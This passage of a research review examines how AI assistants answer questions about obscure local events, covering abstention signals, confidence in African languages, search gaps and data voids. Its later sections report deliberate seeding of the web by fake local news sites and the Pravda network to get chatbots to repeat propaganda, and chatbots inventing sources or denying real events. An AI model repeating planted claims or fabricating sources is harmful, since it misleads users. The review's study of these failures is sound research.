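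Other models rarely abstain. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it declined only 4% of questions even when offered the choice. In Brzezinka's tests, three of four models never declined in 1,600 answers each, although the classifiers could detect unfamiliar names in all of them. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, and 3% of the time when asked about cities.

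Brzezinka attributes this difference to a learned caution about biographies, in addition to whatever the model recognizes. This caution would probably help with the question about the teacher. It would not help with the one about the bridge, and it could make developers overconfident if they tested the model only on questions about people.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why models answer in spite of their own signals. The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or came with too little information. Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every word it could begin with. The researchers subtracted the highest score for any word that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score for any other word. A positive result means the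 model is leaning towards an answer.

This measure was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so it reflected the lack of an answer. But it was positive for an average of 27% of them, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. Nguyen and colleagues traced the measure to a small set of components inside each model. Components that favoured answering tended to act early, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and often didn't fully offset them. A small additional program that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did alone.

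The models thus had better information about when to abstain than their answers showed, and developers may be able to use that information through training or a separate check. However, none of the questions were about small places, and a reading passage with its key sentence missing gives a model clues that a question about a town's bridge does not.

### Confidence in African languages

When a user asks about the bridge in Wolof or Lingala, the model's confidence may indicate much less about whether its answer is correct than it would in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured this in 16 African languages. The main test used 500 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, professionally translated into each language.

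Grimbly's main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart.

Across seven models, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. AUROC is separate from calibration. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence does not help in choosing which answers to withhold.

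Grimbly measured what share of questions a model could answer in an African language without exceeding its English error rate, if it answered the questions it was most confident about and abstained on the rest. On average, the model could answer only 7.6% of the questions.

Low accuracy accounts for part of this. Suppose a model gets 36 of 100 questions right in some language and has an error rate of 30% in English. Even if it were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, it could give only those 36 and about 15 wrong answers, 51 in total, before its error rate reached 30%. For the real models, perfect ranking by confidence would have allowed 50.8%, and imperfect ranking accounts for the fall from there to 7.6%.

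Grimbly adjusted each model's confidence in each language to match how often it was right, which reduced the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the share of questions that the models could safely answer stayed the same, because the adjustment didn't change the order of the confidence scores. Similarly, an assistant could learn to give suitably modest probabilities for its claims about towns in Senegal and still be almost unable to tell which ones were true.

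It is harder to say whether the language itself makes a model's confidence less reliable, because the models got only half as many questions right in the African languages as in English, and confidence is a poor guide on hard questions in any language. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC was 0.54, lower than the average for the African languages across all questions. When Grimbly selected harder English questions so that accuracy matched the African level, the AUROC gap almost disappeared.

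That comparison is between the hardest English questions and African-language questions of every kind. Most of the gap remained when comparing questions whose English versions were equally difficult. But the models still got fewer of the African-language versions right at almost every level of difficulty, so this comparison can't separate the effect of weaker confidence from the effect of questions being harder to answer in those languages. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the remaining gap, which suggests that difficulty reading the language is only part of the problem.

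Whatever the cause, confidence gives users much less warning of an error. But the models were all open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the questions tested general knowledge. Among the models Grimbly studied, confidence became a better guide as accuracy improved, so a stronger model that reads these languages well would probably do better. Questions about local life might also give different results from translated exam questions, since some facts about a Senegalese town may appear online only in Wolof or French.

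### Deciding when not to rely on memory

Even if a model can't perfectly predict when its answers will be wrong, a developer can use a simple rule to decide when to fetch documents for it. Mallen and colleagues looked up how popular the subject of a question was and fetched a document only if its popularity fell below a set level. This improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10%, partly because it avoided fetching documents that could mislead large models on questions about popular subjects, which they already answered well. It also halved the cost of using GPT-3.

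Brzezinka proposes using the model's own familiarity signal for the same purpose. The classifier needs only the question, so it can send an unfamiliar name to a search engine before the model starts writing. Methods that examined finished answers predicted errors better overall. But they work only after the model has produced the guess that the developer hoped to avoid, and one of the best needed five answers to each question.

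Either method could go wrong on local events, because each depends on how well known the subject is. London is one of the places that models' training text covers most, but a collision that closed one of its side streets for an afternoon may appear in that text no more often than the one on the town's bridge. It would be safer to decide by the type of event. If a user asks whether a minor incident took place, the assistant should treat its memory as uninformative and search, even if the place is well known and the model is confident.

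## What search finds and misses, in English and other languages

A search can miss a report that is online. Several recent audits measure how much AI assistants miss, but most use national news, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to a town of 5,000.

### How a local report drops out of a search

Suppose the county's weekly paper did report, on a public web page, that the lorry hit the bridge. The assistant could still fail to use that report for several reasons.

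A search engine may not have a village weekly newspaper's page in its *index*, the stored copy of the web that it searches. Search engines find pages largely by following links, and few sites link to such a newspaper. Even if the page is indexed, the newspaper may block the assistant's crawler, which leaves the assistant with at most a headline and a line or two of text.

The assistant also has to use the right search terms. It writes its query from the user's question, and the user may say "lorry" where the newspaper uses "HGV", or "the bridge" where the newspaper uses its name. Names from other scripts are even harder to match because their spellings vary. One Moroccan city appears in Latin letters as Ksar el-Kebir, El Ksar el Kebir and Alcazarquivir.

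A query that matches the report will match other pages too. The search engine ranks them, and the assistant usually reads only the first few. A national story about lorries and low bridges may rank above the weekly's report because many more sites link to it. Finally, the model has to choose the right page from those it has read.

The earlier estimate of coverage for the bridge closure included a 0.5 chance that a query brings up an indexed page. That figure could be the product of a 0.9 chance that the assistant can open the page, a 0.8 chance that the query matches it and a 0.7 chance that it ranks high enough. Each step usually succeeds, but together they miss about half the indexed reports. If the user writes in a language that the engine handles poorly, reducing the chance of a match to 0.4, coverage drops from 0.15 to about 0.075. An empty search then lowers the probability of a closure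 only from 50% to 48%.

### Two weeks of BBC stories

The most detailed test of assistants with search is the main part of the Stanford audit that also produced the false-premise results. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top stories from six BBC services: the English one for the United States and Canada, the French one for Africa, and those in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the stories are not translated from English. Each day, a language model turned each service's stories into 25 multiple-choice questions in the language of the story. Each question had five options and asked for an exact detail, such as a figure or a place.

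Six assistants answered all 2,100 questions with web search on. The table gives the share they got right.

| Assistant | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

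The assistants relied heavily on search. When the researchers switched it off for the English questions, the four assistants they retested got 51% to 61% right, a fall of 31 to 46 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the models could still work out many answers from what they knew about the people and disputes in the news. They would have much less knowledge to draw on if asked about a bridge they had never read about.

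The multiple-choice options also made the assistants more accurate. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's questions without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Grok 4 fell from 93% to 79% and GPT-5 from 81% to about 65%, according to the project's website, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*. A user who asks when a bridge closed doesn't supply five possible dates, so the lower figures are closer to ordinary use.

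But the lower figures count "I could not find" as a wrong answer. An unknown share of the missing 29% may therefore be abstentions, which a supporter of the source requirement would welcome. Under the threshold rule, with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones score −16, while 71 right answers and 29 abstentions score 71.

### Finding nearly the right page

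In the multiple-choice test, the assistants gave 1,497 wrong answers. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort these by cause and used the majority answer. All three agreed only 54.5% of the time, so the share of errors attributed to each cause is approximate.

In 38.8% of the errors, the search returned nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, the assistant found a page on the right subject that gave different details, and answered from that. These retrieval problems account for 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the correct page accounts for only 3.3%. Better search engines might not fix all the retrieval problems because, as the researchers point out, the model writes the queries and picks the pages.

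Searches that found nothing useful tended to be about very local details. In Hindi, these were often incidents in a single village or decisions by a local administration. This finding is the closest to the bridge case, though it comes from reading the errors rather than from comparing error rates for local and national questions.

Finding a page about nearly the right thing can be more dangerous than finding nothing. BBC Arabic reported the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. GPT-5 found two reports that gave 50,000, possibly an earlier count from the same evacuation. Since 50,000 wasn't among the answer options, it chose 10,000. Similarly, an assistant could find a notice from the day of the collision saying the bridge would reopen the next day, and miss the one that extended the closure by six weeks.

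Even a famous event has details that very few pages record. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a town councillor told the BBC that he had waited until after 17:00 to learn that his wife was safe. When asked what time he learned this, Gemini 3 Pro found several reports of the shooting but not this detail. It added the length of the lockdown to the time of the attack and answered 15:30.

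The formula for an empty search doesn't cover these cases. Before an assistant looking for the bridge closure applies the formula or confirms the event, it should compare the town, bridge and date on the page with those in the question, and tell the user about any that don't match. A report from another town with the same name isn't evidence that this bridge closed, and finding one doesn't mean the search was complete.

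### Why BBC stories are an easy case

When an assistant can't read one outlet's report of a large news story, it can find the same facts in another's. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action over scraping. In the audit, Claude never cited a BBC page, while GPT-5 cited one in 0.2% of its answers and Grok in 28.5%. Claude still got 90% of the questions right, because other outlets had reported the same facts. But if the only paper that covered the bridge blocks an assistant's crawler, the assistant may have no other report to find.

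Paywalls work similarly. In *AI News Audit*, a McGill University study, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four assistants with search about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. The replies covered at least some of what was distinctive in the article 64% of the time when it was behind a paywall and 70% when it was free. Bridgman and Owen attribute the small difference mainly to free versions of the same stories elsewhere, and say a paywall blocks access to a story only when nobody else has an accessible version. Many reports in a village weekly have no such version. Even then, a paywall might not stop every assistant, since some cited paywalled pages directly, including pages from a specialist outlet.

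The BBC results are therefore a poor basis for estimating how well search covers small events. Outright retrieval failures caused wrong answers to only 4.6% of the BBC questions. A developer who inferred from this that search finds about 95% of all events would build an assistant that denies that most unreported bridge closures happened.

### The Hindi gap

All six assistants did worst in Hindi, where their accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The gap is nearly as large without GPT-4o mini, the weakest assistant. Stanford HAI gives an error rate for the remaining five assistants of about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere.

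French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within about two and a half points of English, so the Hindi gap isn't common to all languages other than English. It also doesn't seem to come from a weak grasp of Hindi, because without search GPT-5 got about 60% of the Hindi questions right and about 58% of the English ones. Search added 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi, which means nearly all of GPT-5's gap appeared with search.

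Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines index pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly, or match different spellings of Hindi names less well. Another likely cause is that the assistants tend to answer from English pages. English Wikipedia was the site they cited most for Hindi questions. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but figures of 10% to 12% circulate in English, and GPT-5 answered 10% from an English-language shipping site.

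The assistants' use of English sources can't be the whole explanation. English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, and it was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where the assistants did well. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and The Guardian together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for the leading Russian outlet. English pages presumably do harm only when their details differ from the local report or they omit the event.

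An error that the researchers use to illustrate the problem in French supports this reading. The question was how much land Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who later owned property in Florida, administered from 1813. BBC Afrique had given the answer as 2.02 hectares. Grok used no French sources and answered 141 hectares, the size of a later grant, although its English sources also mentioned a grant of 5 acres, which is 2.02 hectares.

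Suzgun and colleagues can't tell, from outside the companies, which of four possible causes explain the reliance on English. More may have been written about the event in English. Models may favour English because of their training, search engines may rank English pages higher, or models may word their queries in a way that brings up English pages. The remedy depends on the cause. Asking a model to search in Hindi would help if the wording of its queries was the problem, but not if Hindi sites never covered the event.

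Two features of the test make the gap hard to interpret. First, BBC Hindi carries more stories about local affairs, transport and education than the other services, and the assistants did worse on those subjects in every language. Comparing stories on the same subject narrowed the gap without closing it. For the bridge, the subject matters as much as the language, because local and transport stories seem harder to look up even in English. Second, the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, so someone asking from India might get more Hindi pages and better answers.

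The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a larger comparison in 14 languages and concluded that AI assistants misrepresent news whatever the language or country. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

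This is consistent with the Hindi result. The journalists judged whole answers, which can go wrong in many ways that have little to do with language, while the Stanford questions each depended on one detail. Every language in the EBU's study also has a public broadcaster publishing news in it, which many smaller languages lack. The study's results date from 2025, and the EBU had already seen improvement since an earlier BBC test, so the 45% is probably too high for today's assistants.

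### What models do with pages in different languages

Language still matters after a search has found the right page. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) tested this with six open models, using 792 statements. For each statement, a model saw an English question and several relevant English documents, and had to pick the number of the document that supported the statement. The researchers then translated the supporting document, left the others in English and repeated the test. If language made no difference, the models would have picked the right document equally often in both tests.

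| Model | Document in English | In French | In Bengali | In Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 27.2% | 22.4% |

Every model did worse with every language other than English, including Aya, which its developers trained specifically to work in many languages. Some of the loss may come from the machine translations, which could well be worse in Swahili than in French. The models also had to match an English statement to a document in another language, which is harder than matching two English texts. But Ki and colleagues also found that models often cited English documents that were irrelevant to the question.

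Suppose an English-speaking haulier asks about a bridge in a Tanzanian town, and the search returns one Swahili notice and four English pages about other bridges. Based on these results, the model is more likely to overlook the notice than it would be if the notice were in English. A resident who asks in Swahili may get a better answer, since Ki and colleagues found that models also favour documents in the language of the question.

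That resident faces a different obstacle, because the search first has to return the notice. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measures how far a document rises in the results when it is translated into the language of the query. By this measure, the search component gave English documents close to the highest possible preference, often more than it gave documents in the user's own language. These scores may overstate the effect, because they don't include the correction the paper later applies.

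English pages are also less useful to someone who asks in another language. *MLAIRE* (2026) tested a model with either an English passage or one with the same meaning in the language of the question. When the question was not in English, the English passage made the model substantially less accurate and more likely to reply in the wrong language. An assistant checking a local event should therefore search in both the local language and the user's. It can quote the sentence it relies on next to a translation, so that a resident can catch a mistake.

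### When the language of the question changed the event

An older experiment shows how far answers can diverge between languages. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, how many people had died in particular airstrikes, chosen from a database that locates violent events down to the village. They asked about Israeli strikes in Gaza in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish and Kurdish. They repeated each question to see how much the answers varied.

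GPT-3.5's death toll estimates were 34% lower in the attacker's language, plus or minus 11 points. In that language, the model was also more likely to deny that the strike happened or to describe an attack by the other side. So a user could get a false denial in Turkish and a death toll in Kurdish for the same event.

The number of speakers doesn't explain this. Turkish has several times as many speakers as Kurdish, while Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic, yet the difference was in the same direction for both pairs. Steinert and Kazenwadel think that news in the language of the people under attack reports more of the deaths. But the higher figures weren't accurate. For the strikes in Gaza, the model's estimates in both languages exceeded the death tolls in Arabic news reports from the following days. The researchers suspect that the model was repeating tolls from better-known attacks, or running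 totals for the whole conflict.

This result comes from a model from several years ago that answered from memory. A simpler check of GPT-4 showed the same trend, but assistants that search may behave quite differently. The risk would remain wherever the language of the question determines which pages an assistant reads. The University of Zurich points out that most users can hardly notice such a bias, since they ask in one language and never see the answer in the other. In a town where the council publishes in one language and many residents speak another, an assistant could search in both and mention any disagreement.

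### A month of news from Québec

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor, ran a test closer to how people ask for news. In *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, published by J-Source, he describes asking seven chatbots in French, every morning in September 2025, for the five most important events in Québec that day, with a summary of each and a link to a specific article. He recorded 839 responses, apparently counting each event separately.

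Only 37% of the responses had a complete and genuine link. Many other links led to an error page or to the front page of a news site, where a reader would have to search for the story. In 18% of cases the chatbot named no news outlet as its source and relied on government sites, lobby groups or sources that didn't exist.

On 12 September, Gemini reported that Québec's school bus drivers had gone on strike, citing an outlet whose web address means "fictitious example" in French. There was no strike, but school transport was disrupted that day because Lion Electric buses had a technical fault and went out of service. A parent who saw that no bus came might have taken this as confirmation of the strike. Similarly, an assistant could be right that the bridge closed but wrong about the lorry, and a user who checked only the closure would believe both.

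The chatbots also distorted articles they found. The newspaper La Presse reported that 19 of 22 asylum seekers who travelled to Chibougamau, a town in northern Québec, had received job offers there. Grok claimed that they had been mistreated and cited the article. ChatGPT wrote that an accident north of Québec City had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", though the article it cited mentioned no debate. Roy found unsupported conclusions of this kind in 111 stories.

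Roy judged 47% of the summaries accurate and just over 45% partly accurate. In the Stanford audit, assistants rarely misread a correct page, but each question asked for a single fact. Writing three sentences about a story gives a model more chances to add something that isn't in it. Roy was the only judge, and developers have since replaced the products he tested, so his percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The invented strike still shows the risk of treating a named source as evidence without opening it.

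### Which outlets the assistants know

Besides their test with search, Bridgman and Owen asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search off. Some of the stories were from after the models' training ended. GPT-5 mini's training ended in May 2024, and when asked about a water crisis in Calgary that June, it described flash floods that had overwhelmed the storm drains, but the real cause was a broken water main. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave substantive answers about only 7% of the stories from after its training ended.

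Across 18,134 replies, the models cited CBC News, Canada's national public broadcaster, as a source 238 times and recommended it 1,972 times, usually when they couldn't answer. They cited the Montreal Gazette once and recommended it three times. Regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver almost never appeared. Only 10% of replies about stories from the French-language press included French-language outlets.

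All the stories came from national outlets, so recommending the CBC was often reasonable. But for the bridge closure, a user told "I can't confirm this, try CBC News" will find nothing there either, and may conclude that the closure didn't happen. A good referral names a source that would have covered the event, such as the county weekly or the highway authority.

With search on, 52% of the replies linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Naming the source is especially useful for local news, because a resident can tell at once whether a report comes from the town's own paper or a site on another continent. When users named an outlet in the question and asked for sources, the assistants named it in 74% to 97% of replies. This was an easy test, since they only had to repeat the name, but it suggests that developers could make naming sources the default.

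### Voting questions and official sources

Unlike most local subjects, elections nearly always have an official source. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American democracy group States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on questions such as how to register to vote and who is running for governor. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error, but none did in January and February 2026.

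Part of that improvement came from a change in early February, when Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses in the later round were such lists, with no text that could be wrong. The two rounds also covered different states and questions.

When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 89% of its lists omitted declared candidates. Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting more, was the hardest of the three states. States United counted lists with missing candidates as accurate but incomplete. However, an assistant that treated such a list as complete could wrongly tell a user that a little-known candidate wasn't running.

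The assistants did best on the most local question in the test, which asked for the user's nearest polling place and gave only the state. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 88% of these answers, compared with 34% for other questions. Google's written summaries mentioned it every time, compared with half the time for other questions. States United says this is because the assistants couldn't know the voter's address and had nowhere else to send them.

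An assistant could treat the bridge the same way if the highway authority publishes a map of current closures. To check last spring's closure, it would need an archive or someone to ask. It would also have to work out whether a county, state or national agency is responsible for the bridge, a step it can skip for elections because every American state has one well-known election site. Asking the user for the road number would help, since the class of road often determines who maintains the bridge.

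## What models do when search finds nothing or only unreliable pages

An assistant that can search the web doesn't always do so. When it does, the results may not answer the question, or the only pages that answer it may be false.

### When the assistant doesn't search

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise, and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation.

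Wired called such answers expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the difference to ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

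Searching costs money and slows the reply, so assistants use automatic routing to decide which questions need it. The companies don't disclose how the routing works. A router may wrongly classify a question as answerable from the model's memory, or give it fewer resources for some other reason. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged a question as "likely fraud".

We can't tell from two replies why ChatGPT changed its answer, because replies vary between attempts and more about the raid was online by 5 January. But if ChatGPT was answering from memory, it had no basis for a denial. A memory that ends in September 2024 has zero coverage of events in January 2026, so under the formula for an empty search, finding nothing there leaves the odds unchanged.

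The error about Maduro was easy to discover and didn't last. Any news site contradicted it, journalists reported it, and future models will learn about the raid from a huge number of pages. If an assistant denies last spring's bridge closure, a journalist is unlikely to retest the assistant two days later. No surge of news will prompt a router to search, and the next model may not have a single page about the closure in its training text, so the false denial could survive several new versions of the assistant. Perplexity's wording would make it worse, because an insurer's clerk who reads that "credible reporting" doesn't support a shopkeeper's claim will assume that somebody looked for reports.

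### When the results don't answer the question

A search for the bridge will usually return pages about the town or other bridges, and will rarely return nothing. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, examined what models do with documents like these. They call documents *sufficient* if they support a plausible answer to the question. A history of the bridge is relevant to whether it closed last spring, but insufficient. A closure notice with the right dates is sufficient even if it is forged, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true.

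The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions and their documents by hand, and judged the documents insufficient for 52 questions. The table shows how five models from 2024 responded to those 52.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
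| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Every model abstained at least half the time. But only GPT-4o scores above zero if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and no model does if it loses 3.

Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less once they have documents. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. These figures seem to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of its questions, so a model that abstained only when they were insufficient would have abstained on about 23%. Most of the fall could therefore be an improvement.

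*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure appears to cover only the questions for which the documents were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers suspect that having any text at all makes a model more confident. If so, five pages about other bridges could be worse for the haulier than no results.

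A developer can have a second model check whether the documents are sufficient before the assistant answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels 93% of the time. But abstaining whenever documents are insufficient would discard some correct answers, because in larger tests the leading models still got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check with the answering model's own confidence, which improved the accuracy of the answers it gave by up to 10%. Some of the correct answers given without sufficient documents were probably lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, so counting them overstates how useful guessing is.

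### When to stop searching

An assistant that finds nothing useful can search again. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects responses to questions that have no answer. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about things nobody knows, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Some had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and others were too vague, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. Nine models answered the questions with and without search. In the main test, they could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

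Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but models correctly abstained on fewer of the unanswerable ones (47.7%, down from 53.6%). (The paper prints 54.7% for the abstention rate without search, but its nine scores average 53.6%.) Most of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

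Search therefore helped overall, if answerable and unanswerable questions count equally. On these figures, it would reduce the number of correct responses only if about two thirds or more of the questions were unanswerable. That could be true of questions about a small town, but probably not of questions in general.

Vague questions were the hardest. Models recognized only 27.7% of them as unanswerable when they couldn't search and 22.0% when they could. "Did the bridge close?" is just as vague when several towns share a name, and asking the user which town they mean would be better than continuing to search.

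When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and peaked at around seven, but it abstained less and less on unanswerable ones. GPT-4o-mini also abstained less when the conversation already included a run of questions it could answer, so a user who has just asked about the town's population, mayor and railway station may be more likely to get an invented answer about the bridge.

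The content of the pages affected abstention much more than the number of searches did. When every relevant page seemed to support an answer to an unanswerable question, six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When every relevant page indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained 89% to 99% of the time. But only 13% to 22% of the pages that the searches returned indicated this. Few people publish a page to say that something is unknown, and probably nobody has done so for the bridge's status last April.

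Telling the models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, even without such pages, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

Unlike all these unanswerable questions, the question of whether the bridge closed has an answer that somebody knows, so another search may find the notice. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product built on this idea. One component checks whether the documents are sufficient, identifies what is missing, and sends the system back to look for it. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's allergic reactions, the first search finds nothing, and a second search for "rashes" succeeds. The system answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly when it had to choose among four collections of documents.

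Those questions all had known answers, so the test rewards persistence but doesn't measure whether the system stops when there is nothing to find. A hospital also keeps its patients' records in a few databases, while reports of a bridge closure could be on any website or none. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found that longer retrieved text brings in more irrelevant material, which makes answers worse. For a local event, the assistant should therefore search somewhere different each time, such as the highway authority's site or the bus company's, and stop once it has tried the likely places.

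### When unreliable pages fill the gap

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search term a *data void* when the relevant information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A data void can form when little has been published about an event, but it does little harm until someone fills it with false information.

A single post can be enough to fill such a gap. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest to reach the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had appeared nowhere on the web. The blogger Anil Dash beat the professionals with one post, which his many readers linked to. It was still the top result fifteen years later. A town gossip's post about the teacher could stay at the top just as long, since there may be no other page with both the teacher's name and the word "arrested".

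Golebiewski and boyd's later report, quoted at length by Nieman Lab, distinguishes five kinds of data void. The one closest to local events occurs when news breaks and people search for words that few pages contain yet. After the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a loose network of people tried to link the gunman to left-wing groups by posting on Twitter and Reddit before news stories appeared. They knew that search engines favour those sites when there is little else to show. News organizations eventually fill this kind of void, but if none covers the town where an event happened, people may only ever find the early posts.

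*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google places warning banners on some results it judges to be low-quality, low-relevance or rapidly changing. A search engine could pass the same warning to an assistant, which otherwise has to detect poor results itself.

### Newspapers that don't exist

When a local event has little online record, a report in the local paper is among the best evidence an assistant can find, and propagandists have exploited this. In 2024, NewsGuard described 167 websites that posed as local news outlets and spread false stories serving Russian interests. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, was behind them. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) names two of the sites, the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor, tested ten leading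 chatbots on these stories and found that they repeated the falsehoods 31.75% of the time. The test used nearly 600 prompts based on 19 false stories, according to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*.

NewsGuard includes prompts that imitate malicious users, so that rate doesn't estimate what ordinary users see. The examples Sadeghi discusses also concern the war in Ukraine and its leaders, not local events such as road closures. But they show that a plausible masthead can be enough for a model to accept a site as a newspaper. Someone who lives in Flagstaff could recognize the site as fake far more easily.

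Another of Sadeghi's examples resembles the rumour about the teacher. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish flying instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, though several of its employees had that name. Before then, the name had been associated online only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so a search for it would have found little besides the false story. Several chatbots repeated the story. A search for a private person's name usually finds just as little, and a teacher has no press office to issue a denial.

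### Deliberate seeding or missing coverage?

Some propagandists want to influence AI models directly. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This tactic, called *LLM grooming*, involves flooding the web with false claims so that models absorb them in training or find them by searching. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers.

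Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that result. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test, with 13 English prompts, on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They gave each chatbot each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 responses.

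Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim, and Gemini gave two thirds of those. Thirty-four responses (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, but only four used the link to support the claim. Most of the rest included a warning, but about a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". The citations depended heavily on the type of prompt.

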